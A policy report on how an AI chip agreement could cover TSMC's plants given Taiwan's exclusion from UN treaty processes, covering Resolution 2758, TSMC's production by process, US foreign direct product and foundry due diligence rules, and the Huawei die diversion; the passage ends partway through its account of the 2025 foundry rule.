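# Taiwan's exclusion from treaties and how an AI agreement could cover TSMC

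## Why Taiwan cannot sign and why its chip plants matter

Taiwan is an island of about 23 million people off the coast of China. It has its own elected government, courts and army, and its official name is the Republic of China. The People's Republic of China, which governs the mainland from Beijing, claims the island as a province. Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, and it cannot join most multilateral treaties. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is based there, is the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). It makes nearly all the advanced processors that train and run AI systems.

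Governments may one day agree to limit or track AI chips. Such an agreement would have to cover factories in Taiwan, whose government has no accepted way to ratify it.

### How a state joins a treaty, and where Taiwan is stopped

*Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a manual for treaty drafters by the UN's legal office, describes the usual steps. The negotiating states first adopt a text, by consensus or by vote, and their representatives then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state. Each government must first get whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, by sending a document called an instrument of ratification to the treaty's depositary. A state that missed the period for signature can usually accede instead, with the same legal effect as ratifying.

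A treaty enters into force once it meets a condition in its own text, most often a set number of ratifications. Some treaties instead require acceptance by states that hold a given share of a trade. The rules of the International Copper Study Group, for example, were to take effect definitively when states with at least 80 percent of the copper trade had accepted them. A chip agreement with a similar threshold would struggle to reach it without Taiwan. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, a treaty in force binds only the states that have consented to it.

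The depositary keeps the treaty's original text, receives signatures and ratifications, checks that they are in proper form and tells the other states about them. Any state or organization can serve as depositary, and the UN Secretary-General does so for more than 500 treaties. Most of the work is clerical, but when a ratification arrives from a government whose standing is disputed, the depositary has to accept it or send it back.

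Taiwan can complete the domestic steps of joining a treaty like any other government. Its legislature can approve the text and its president can sign a ratification. The difficulty comes in depositing that ratification, and it depends partly on who the treaty allows to join. Many treaties, including the 1992 UN climate convention, use the Vienna formula, which opens them to members of the UN, members of its specialized agencies (such as the World Health Organization), parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and any other state that the General Assembly invites. Taiwan is in none of these groups, so it follows the climate talks through experts who attend with non-governmental organizations. It also can't easily get into one of the groups, because China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as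 Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) notes that some entities that otherwise looked like states could not enter the UN because a permanent member opposed them.

Other treaties, including the conventions on chemical weapons and landmines and the nuclear test ban treaty, are open to "all States", so Taiwan could at least argue that it is a state. Secretaries-General have repeatedly declined to judge such arguments because they consider deciding what counts as a state to be outside their competence. In December 1973 the General Assembly told them to follow the Assembly's practice and to ask for its opinion when that seems advisable. The UN's lawyers consider that the Assembly already settled the question for Taiwan in 1971, when it recognized Beijing's representatives as the only legitimate representatives of China. The United Nations manual concludes that the Secretary-General will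 not accept instruments from "the Taiwan Province of China".

Taiwan ran into this practice in 2007, when one of its few diplomatic allies tried to deposit Taiwan's ratification of the UN convention on discrimination against women (Yu-Jie Chen (2023), in *Breaking Through the Challenges of Taiwan's International Engagement*). Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, replied that the UN considered Taiwan in every respect "an integral part" of the People's Republic. After the United States and other governments objected, Ban confirmed that the UN would stop using the phrase "Taiwan is a part of China", but he did not change the practice. In 2010 the UN published two internal legal memoranda in which its lawyers described Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status" and denied that the authorities in Taipei have any governmental status.

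Taiwan does belong to some important bodies, including the World Trade Organization, because their rules admit members that are not states. Looser forms of participation, such as observer status, have tended to depend on whether Beijing approves. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 with Beijing's tacit consent, but the Assembly has rejected its requests since a party that Beijing considers less friendly took office in Taipei.

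### Resolution 2758 and three readings of it

The decision behind this practice is General Assembly Resolution 2758, adopted on 25 October 1971. The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN. Its government lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan, but kept China's seat for another 22 years. The resolution gave the seat to the People's Republic of China, restoring "all its rights" and recognizing its government's representatives as China's only legitimate representatives to the UN. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the Republic of China's leader, from the UN and its related organizations.

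The resolution does not contain the words "Taiwan" or "Republic of China". It does not address who owns the island, whether it is a state, or who represents its people abroad.

The debate does not settle these points either. The United States wanted both governments to have seats, and its side drafted a "dual representation" resolution, but the Assembly adopted Resolution 2758 first, so the American draft never came to a vote. *Statehood in troubled waters* (Gazzini, 2023) quotes the Soviet delegate, who called Taiwan a Chinese province, and Costa Rica's, who spoke of a new state on the mainland and an old one reduced to the island. *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access* (Drun and Glaser, 2022) collects statements by states that voted for Resolution 2758 and finds that even they held varied views of Taiwan.

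**Beijing** gave its fullest recent account in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The paper argues that in 1949 a new government replaced an old one inside the same state, whose borders did not change, so the new government inherited everything, including Taiwan and the UN seat. The ministry says the resolution names neither the Republic of China nor Taiwan as the party to expel because the UN takes representatives only from sovereign states. In Beijing's view, the Republic of China had ceased to be a government of China and Taiwan had never been a state, so the drafters could not properly have named either. On this reading, the Assembly permanently settled the representation of all of China, including Taiwan. In support, the ministry cites the 2010 legal opinions and the 183 countries that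 have diplomatic relations with Beijing.

**Taipei** holds that the resolution concerns only China's seat. Taiwan's government argued in *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (2022) that the Assembly neither authorized Beijing to represent Taiwan in the UN system nor declared Taiwan part of the People's Republic. It maintains that neither side is subordinate to the other and that only the government Taiwan's voters elect can represent them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the foreign ministry repeated this position when Beijing's paper appeared and added that the People's Republic has never governed the island.

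Washington agrees with Taipei about the resolution, although it has recognized Beijing as the government of China since 1979, keeps only unofficial relations with Taipei and does not support Taiwanese independence. It holds that the Assembly left open both Taiwan's status and its participation in international bodies. In 2021 Rick Waters, a senior State Department official, said publicly that Beijing misuses the resolution to keep Taiwan out. In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a bill stating that the resolution did not address Taiwan's representation or take a position on its sovereignty.

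Taipei and Washington seem to have the better case on the text alone. Beijing's conclusion depends on the premise that Taiwan already belonged to the People's Republic, which the resolution does not state. The UN manual relies on the same premise, using the name "Taiwan Province of China" instead of arguing for it. Chen adds that the Assembly has no legal power to rule on statehood, and that many governments with embassies in Beijing have never accepted Beijing's claim to the island. Taipei's position also has a weak point, because the government that the Assembly expelled still sits in Taipei under the same official name, and for decades it insisted, as Beijing does, that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. International lawyers remain divided on Taiwan's legal status. Gazzini argues that it meets the standard tests of statehood (a population, a territory, a government and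 the capacity for foreign relations), but the textbooks he surveys describe it as anything from a "quasi-State" to territory that legally belongs to Beijing.

For an AI agreement, the UN's practice matters more than the legal merits. The UN's lawyers have applied Beijing's conclusion for decades, and the obvious way to change that practice would be a new vote in the General Assembly, where nearly every member has diplomatic relations with Beijing. If an agreement names the Secretary-General as depositary and makes no special provision for Taiwan, Taiwan will not be able to ratify it. Beijing would presumably regard its own ratification as covering Taiwan, but it has no authority over anyone there and could not send an inspector to a plant in Hsinchu.

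### How much TSMC makes, and where

Companies other than TSMC make many of the world's chips. Micron makes its own memory chips, for instance, and GlobalFoundries, a rival foundry, shipped the equivalent of 2.3 million large wafers in 2025, against TSMC's 15 million. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant builds many chips at once.) Donald Trump was therefore wrong when he said on 4 December 2026 that TSMC makes almost 100 percent of the world's chips, as News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) pointed out the same day. The very high percentages apply to narrower categories, which are easy to confuse.

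In the best-known estimate, from April 2024, the US Commerce Department said TSMC made more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process information rather than just store it. That figure is the company's share, wherever its plants are. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (May 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan. This is the closest to what a treaty drafter would want to know, but it is only a rough figure because Stimson does not specify which manufacturing processes count as most advanced.

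Both estimates may be a little high for the newest process. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung each had a 2-nanometer product on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. (Nanometer labels are names for generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer.) TSMC's volume is probably much larger, though. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post and a weak source, put TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity at around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of the year (some estimates are as high as 140,000), compared with perhaps 40,000 for Intel's competing line.

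Market researchers also publish a lower figure, TSMC's share of revenue among pure-play foundries (firms that only make other companies' designs). Counterpoint put that share at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73 percent, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). TrendForce estimated 72.5 percent for the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These totals include cheap chips for cars and appliances and leave out the chips Intel makes for itself, so they are a poor guide to who controls the supply of AI processors.

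TSMC's revenue breakdown does not list AI chips separately. The nearest category is high-performance computing, which was 66 percent of revenue in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This category includes both AI accelerators (the specialized processors that do most AI computation) and ordinary central processors. The evidence that TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips is mostly its customer list, which includes Nvidia. On the same call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that almost all designers of central processors for AI data centers are also customers.

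TSMC does report how its wafer revenue divides by process. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the newest split, for the third quarter of 2026. The table shows that split alongside where TSMC runs each process now and where it plans to add it.

| Process | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, Q3 2026 | Where TSMC makes it now | Announced additions abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
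| 2 nm | 8% | Taiwan (Hsinchu, Kaohsiung) | Arizona |
| 3 nm | 33% | Taiwan (mainly Tainan) | Arizona 2027, Japan 2028 |
| 5 nm, including 4 nm | 28% | Taiwan, Arizona | |
| 7 nm | 10% | Taiwan | |
| Older processes | 21% | Taiwan, Japan, China and elsewhere | Germany |

TSMC's 2- and 3-nanometer processes together brought in 41 percent of its wafer revenue, and for now all of that production is in Taiwan. TSMC classes processes of 7 nanometers and smaller as "advanced", and these brought in 79 percent. Some of that 79 percent comes from Arizona, but the company's breakdown by process does not show how much.

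Arizona is the only place outside Taiwan where TSMC makes leading-edge chips, if 4 nanometers still counts as leading-edge. The first plant has produced 4-nanometer chips since late 2024, and TrendForce reports that its yield, the proportion of chips that work, now matches that of the Taiwanese plants. A second plant is due to start 3-nanometer production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC broke ground on the site's fifth phase on 4 December 2026 as part of a $265 billion plan, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). The site also needs a plant for advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to its memory. TSMC was still preparing the ground for its first packaging plant there when TrendForce published its report.

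TSMC's existing plant in Japan makes older kinds of chip, such as image sensors. A 3-nanometer plant at Kumamoto should follow in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). TSMC's plants in mainland China, at Nanjing and Shanghai, make only chips from generations older than 7 nanometers. They are the only TSMC plants that Beijing could open to inspectors on its own authority.

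Production will become less concentrated in Taiwan, but slowly. TrendForce expects Arizona to hold about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below once the announced projects are complete, with most of the rest still in Taiwan. The extra $100 billion that TSMC pledged to Arizona in July 2026 could raise that share. But the company plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and only five or six abroad, according to 张's (2026) account of its October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. Wei has said that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production takes five to seven years. If governments concluded an agreement in the next few years, the plants would therefore be distributed roughly as they are now.

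### Why an agreement might regulate chips, and how it could reach Taiwan

Chips are probably the easiest part of AI development for an outsider to count. Anyone who has a model's code and weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can copy them in minutes, and research ideas also spread easily. AI processors, by contrast, are physical objects made in a small number of plants, which depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Training and running the most capable systems takes very large numbers of these processors, so an agreement could cap how many each party holds, require a record of every sale, or have plants report what they ship. These controls would not cover chips already in use unless owners had to declare them, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. But if the parties regulated new production and left out Taiwan, the agreement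 would miss most of that production.

There are several ways an AI agreement's rules might cover TSMC's plants without Taiwan ratifying the agreement. The United States could apply its own export law to the plants, which depend on American technology. Taiwan could impose equivalent controls under its own law. Washington and Taipei could put the obligations into a bilateral agreement, signed by their unofficial representative offices. The AI agreement could include a clause letting Taiwan join as something other than a state, as some fisheries and trade treaties do. Or Taiwan could declare on its own that it will keep the agreement's rules, and try to get other governments to rely on that declaration.

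## The 2020 Huawei cutoff: US law reaches TSMC's plants in Taiwan

In September 2020 TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had been its second-largest customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had banned the sales. No treaty required TSMC to stop, and Taiwan's own law still allowed the sales. If the United States joined an AI agreement, it could use export controls in the same way to apply the agreement to TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

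### Why the 2019 listing did not stop TSMC

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign companies and organizations that others need a US licence to supply. But the listing applied only to goods "subject to" US export regulations, and TSMC concluded that its chips for Huawei were not.

Those regulations cover goods located in the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and some goods made abroad. In 2019 the usual test for foreign-made goods was how much American content they had. A foreign-made product going to a buyer in China came under US law if

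value of controlled US content ÷ price of the product > 25 percent.

Only parts, materials and software that end up in the product count toward its US content. A $100 chip with $10 of controlled American content has a 10 percent share, so the supplier needs no licence. The American machines that etched and inspected the chip may have cost TSMC hundreds of millions of dollars, but they stay in the plant, so they add nothing to the share. A foundry that depends completely on American equipment can therefore still pass this test easily.

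The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a rule based on how goods are made. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, puts goods made abroad under US export law because their makers used US technology or equipment. Its general version survives as paragraph (b) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. It covers only goods that the United States controls for national security reasons, and only when they go to certain countries. Ordinary phone processors were not on the national security list.

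### The May and August 2020 rules

On 15 May 2020 BIS announced a version of the direct product rule written for Huawei. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2020), a supplier needed a licence if Huawei had produced or developed the item, the item was the direct product of certain listed technology or software, and the supplier knew it was going to a listed Huawei company. The rule also covered items from plants whose essential equipment was a product of listed US technology. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said Huawei had stepped up its efforts to undermine the 2019 restrictions, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions*. TSMC confirmed its first Arizona plant the day BIS announced the rule.

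*TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May. BIS let foundries finish chips they had started before that date and ship them until 14 September, according to Orrick's *International Trade & Compliance Alert* (2020). C.C. Wei of TSMC later said that shipments had stopped on 15 September, and the company expected to supply Huawei with nothing in the fourth quarter, according to Caixin's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020). He declined to comment on reports that Washington had licensed a limited supply.

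The May rule left a large gap because Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed, such as phone processors from Taiwan's MediaTek, even if TSMC had made them. The law firm Skadden (2020) noted that the rule was aimed at chips foreign foundries made to Huawei's own specifications and seemed to spare American chip designers. On 17 August BIS closed the gap by dropping the requirement that the design be Huawei's.

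The Kirin 9000, a phone processor that TSMC made in 2020, shows how the test works. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, designed it, which was enough to meet the design condition in the May rule. HiSilicon's engineers used American design software, and TSMC built the chip in Taiwan on its 5-nanometer process, using American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers. The regulation defines a "major component" of a plant as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single inspection machine derived from listed US technology can therefore bring a plant's output, including unfinished wafers, under the rule.

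The licence requirement also depends on who receives the chip. Since August 2020 the supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a listed Huawei company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or that the chip will go into equipment that Huawei makes or orders. TSMC was selling the Kirin 9000 to Huawei itself, so it knew the buyer and needed a licence. BIS's policy was to presume denial for chips that support 5G, as this one did. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* reports that TSMC had delivered only 8.8 million of the 15 million 5-nanometer chips that Huawei had ordered, though it is a weak source for the exact numbers.

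The table shows when TSMC would have needed a US licence to sell three kinds of phone chip from its plants in Taiwan.

| Chip and buyer | After the 2019 listing | After the May 2020 rule | After the August 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's design, sold to Huawei | Only above 25% US content | Yes | Yes |
| MediaTek's design, sold to Huawei | Only above 25% US content | Only above 25% US content | Yes |
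| Apple's design, sold to Apple | No | No | No |

Huawei accounted for about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and for none after the third quarter of 2020. The loss barely affected TSMC. When the company announced the cutoff, its second-quarter revenue was up 28.9 percent from a year earlier, according to Caixin (2020), and total revenue rose again in the fourth quarter because other customers took the capacity Huawei had used. The episode shows that TSMC will give up a major customer when others are waiting. A treaty that capped production of AI chips for all customers would be a harder test, since no other buyer could legally fill the gap.

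### From one company to advanced AI chips everywhere

BIS soon used the same method on other targets. In February 2022 it gathered the versions of the rule into section 734.9 of its regulations, according to the Federal Register (2022). Later that month, less than a day after Russian forces invaded Ukraine, it added versions for Russia and Belarus. That year it also extended the Huawei model to Chinese organizations it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to Learn Export Compliance.

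The version that matters most for an AI agreement is paragraph (h), the advanced computing rule, which dates from 7 October 2022, when BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips. Unlike the Huawei rule, which depends on who is buying, paragraph (h) begins with what the chip can do. BIS measures this mainly by "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-center chip has fallen into the strictest category if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores lower but packs a lot of performance into a small area.

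Until 2025 the advanced computing rule also depended on where the chip was going. The November 2024 text covered chips bound for three groups of countries, which included China and the other countries under US arms embargoes. It also covered chips going anywhere to a company that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, in Macau or one of the embargoed countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the advanced computing rule, paragraph (h), to chips going anywhere and would have required licences for most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but left companies unsure which parts of it still applied.

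BIS settled the question on 19 November 2026 with a rule that rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of paragraph (h), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US export law therefore applies to an AI processor that meets the performance test and that TSMC makes with listed US technology, wherever its foreign buyer is.

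These US controls apply worldwide, but not every sale needs a licence. TSMC's customer normally needs no licence to send an H200 from Taiwan to a German company's data center in Germany. It would need one to send the chip to a Chinese company's data center in Germany or to a buyer in China. The November rule also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some buyers headquartered in the United States.

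The same rule that tightened foundries' duties also regulates how buyers use chips. Suppliers now need a licence for AI chips if they know that a data center in any country will use them to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the capacity of roughly 760 H200s.

Much of the legal basis for an AI agreement to cover TSMC therefore already exists. BIS could change the conditions it attaches to TSMC's exports to other countries without claiming new authority over them. For instance, it could require a report on every shipment of AI chips instead of a licence for some.

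Chips shipped to the United States are a more serious gap. US export rules treat a shipment between two foreign countries as a re-export, but they do not require a licence to send a chip from Taiwan to Texas. American companies are the largest buyers of AI processors. If the agreement capped what each party could hold, the United States would need a different law to apply the cap to its own companies.

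### Why TSMC complies

TSMC could not run its leading-edge plants without American suppliers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. TSMC's customers design most of their chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence, both Californian companies. Even the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML use a light source that an ASML subsidiary developed in San Diego. The plants also need spare parts, software updates and visits from the suppliers' engineers, so a US cutoff would disrupt production fairly quickly.

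Skadden warned in 2020 that the Huawei rule might push foundries toward equipment from other countries. Switching would take TSMC many years and might not free it from the rule. The rule covers equipment "whether made in the U.S. or a foreign country" if the equipment is itself the product of listed US technology or software, so a Japanese etching machine could still be covered.

TSMC also depends on American buyers. Customers in North America, including Apple, Nvidia and AMD, accounted for about three-quarters of its revenue in 2025. They would have to be careful about dealing with a supplier that openly broke US export law.

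A person who wilfully breaks the rules can also face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For civil violations, BIS can impose a fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. In 2023 Seagate, an American disk-drive maker, agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling drives to Huawei in breach of the 2020 rule. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from receiving American goods and technology. After BIS issued one against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, in April 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within a month.

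It is therefore hard to imagine TSMC refusing outright. But the rule depends on what a supplier knows, and Huawei still got some TSMC-made chips after 2020. According to an unnamed Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune (2024), TSMC discovered in October 2024 that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, and it told the American and Taiwanese authorities. TSMC maintained that it had not itself supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

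### How lasting the US controls have been

The more serious doubt is whether Washington would keep the rule in force. A government that joins a treaty usually has to give notice before it withdraws, and other parties can object if it breaks the terms. BIS can change an export rule much more easily. Its ban on ZTE, for example, lasted about three months. Trump took up ZTE's case with Xi Jinping, China's president, during trade talks, and BIS lifted the ban after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its management.

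US policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits. Three months later it told Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with a 25 percent cut for the government.

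BIS put the December decision into effect in January 2026. For the H200 and similar chips, it replaced an effective presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures. The chips also had to undergo independent testing in the United States, so those from Taiwan had to go there before going to China.

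Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

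Far fewer chips arrived, at least at first. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the number shipped so far was "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Beijing was also restricting the trade. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case, but each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the third quarter. It had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

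Washington tightened its limit on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then relaxed the limit on the more powerful H200 within a year. It kept part of the control, since it never approved direct sales of the newer Blackwell chips. But no treaty partner could rely on a threshold that changes this much in a year.

The 50 percent affiliates rule is a clearer case of bargaining. BIS issued it on 30 September 2025 to extend Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. Without the rule, a listed company can often keep buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to the notice, the law allows BIS to make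 such changes without first asking for public comment.

China made a parallel concession. According to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026), it suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and has now extended that suspension to 27 January 2027. These metals are used in chips and weapons. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the American extension as part of the trade truce. If BIS's rules were the only thing holding TSMC to an AI agreement, the United States could negotiate over them in the next round of talks about minerals or tariffs.

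The October 2022 controls restricted shipments of American equipment to advanced chip plants in China, but BIS gave TSMC a one-year exemption for its plant in Nanjing. It later granted the plant "validated end-user" status, which had no expiry date and let suppliers ship approved equipment without separate licences. In 2025 BIS revoked that status with effect from 31 December, then granted TSMC a licence covering 2026. The plant has kept running, but it now depends on permission that BIS must renew every year. This gives Washington more control over TSMC and makes its use of that control harder to predict.

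Other parties to an AI agreement would also have trouble checking whether Washington was enforcing it. BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. The public knows how many Nvidia and AMD chips it approved for China only because Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release the records. Even those tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the chips as approved but not shipped. Beijing would need better evidence, particularly since it regards the controls as hostile. In July 2026 it denounced proposed new controls as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

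Congress could make the controls harder to relax by writing them into a statute. In November 2026, amid a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Chinese companies, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called for a vote on the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach that bill and two others to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

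Congress could use the same approach for an AI agreement by ordering BIS to keep certain controls on TSMC's chips for as long as the agreement is in force. A president could not then trade away those controls alone, although a later Congress could repeal the law. Such a statute would make the foreign direct product rule a strong way for the United States to carry out its side of the agreement, because other governments would not have to rely on whatever the current administration wanted from Beijing.

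## TSMC-made chips inside Huawei processors and the foundry rules that followed

Even if Congress wrote the US controls into law, they would still depend on what TSMC knows about its orders. In 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another Chinese company were inside Huawei's AI processors. The US government responded with a rule for foundries in January 2025 and tightened it in November 2026. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because any limit on who may buy chips gives a forbidden buyer a reason to order through someone else.

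### How Huawei got the dies

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of the company's main AI processors. Such a processor contains one or more dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) packaged with memory chips. TechInsights identified a die as TSMC's work and told TSMC before publishing. By then Huawei had been cut off from TSMC for four years.

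The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, which left it unclear how the dies had reached Huawei.

Within weeks, in November 2024, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on processes of 7 nanometers or smaller. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore. BIS also issued its new rule for foundries that month, which *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) describes as a response to the diversion.

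The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the Huawei dies and that Huawei had all of them, citing government officials. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at almost three million. Neither figure comes from TSMC. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, joins two of these dies in one package, so two million would be enough for up to a million processors. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, Huawei got the equivalent of about five years' production through one intermediary, though some analysts thought his figure was too low.

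The Commerce Department also investigated TSMC. The investigation was still open in April 2025, when Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. The penalty could be that large because the maximum fine rises with the value of the sales. A payment of $1 billion would have been about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

TSMC could be liable even if it never suspected Sophgo. Under the Huawei rule, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew Huawei was involved, though US regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If the die was powerful enough to need a licence for China, TSMC also broke the stricter advanced computing rule by shipping it to a Chinese designer without one, whoever used it afterwards. BIS can impose civil fines for this without proving that TSMC knew.

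### What a foundry can and cannot see

TSMC did not recognize an AI processor, even though a foundry has its customer's name and the full layout of the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which contains the foundry rule and BIS's reasons for it, offers some explanations. Contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing confidential material such as the design file. Even if the foundry is allowed to analyse the file, working out the chip's performance from it is hard, and a dishonest customer can understate that performance.

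The foundry may also never see the finished product. A customer can order dies that each stay just under a limit, then pay another company to join several of them into a package that exceeds it. TSMC warned investors in its annual report for 2024 that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final use or user of its chips.

BIS had already tried to help foundries in October 2023 by publishing a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must investigate before it ships. The flag applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limit, and the red flag did not help foundries check what customers had told them about those chips.

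### The January 2025 rule, step by step

The foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Before the rule, a foundry could generally treat a chip as uncontrolled unless something looked wrong. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip until someone it trusts confirms that it isn't.

Before shipping certain logic chips, foundries and packaging firms must presume that the chips belong to the strictest category of AI processor and are designed for data centers. The presumption applies to any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or smaller, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat). This covers far more than AI chips, including the phone and laptop processors TSMC makes on these processes. The rule also covers transfers within a country, so US law can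 apply when TSMC delivers dies to a packaging firm elsewhere in Taiwan.

BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption. One depends on who designed the chip, and the other two on who packages it.

The presumption does not apply to a chip if its designer is "approved" or "authorized". Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and listed by name. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek. A committee of US agencies decides whether to add a company after considering its ownership, export-control record and history of buying advanced chips. Companies cannot apply if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

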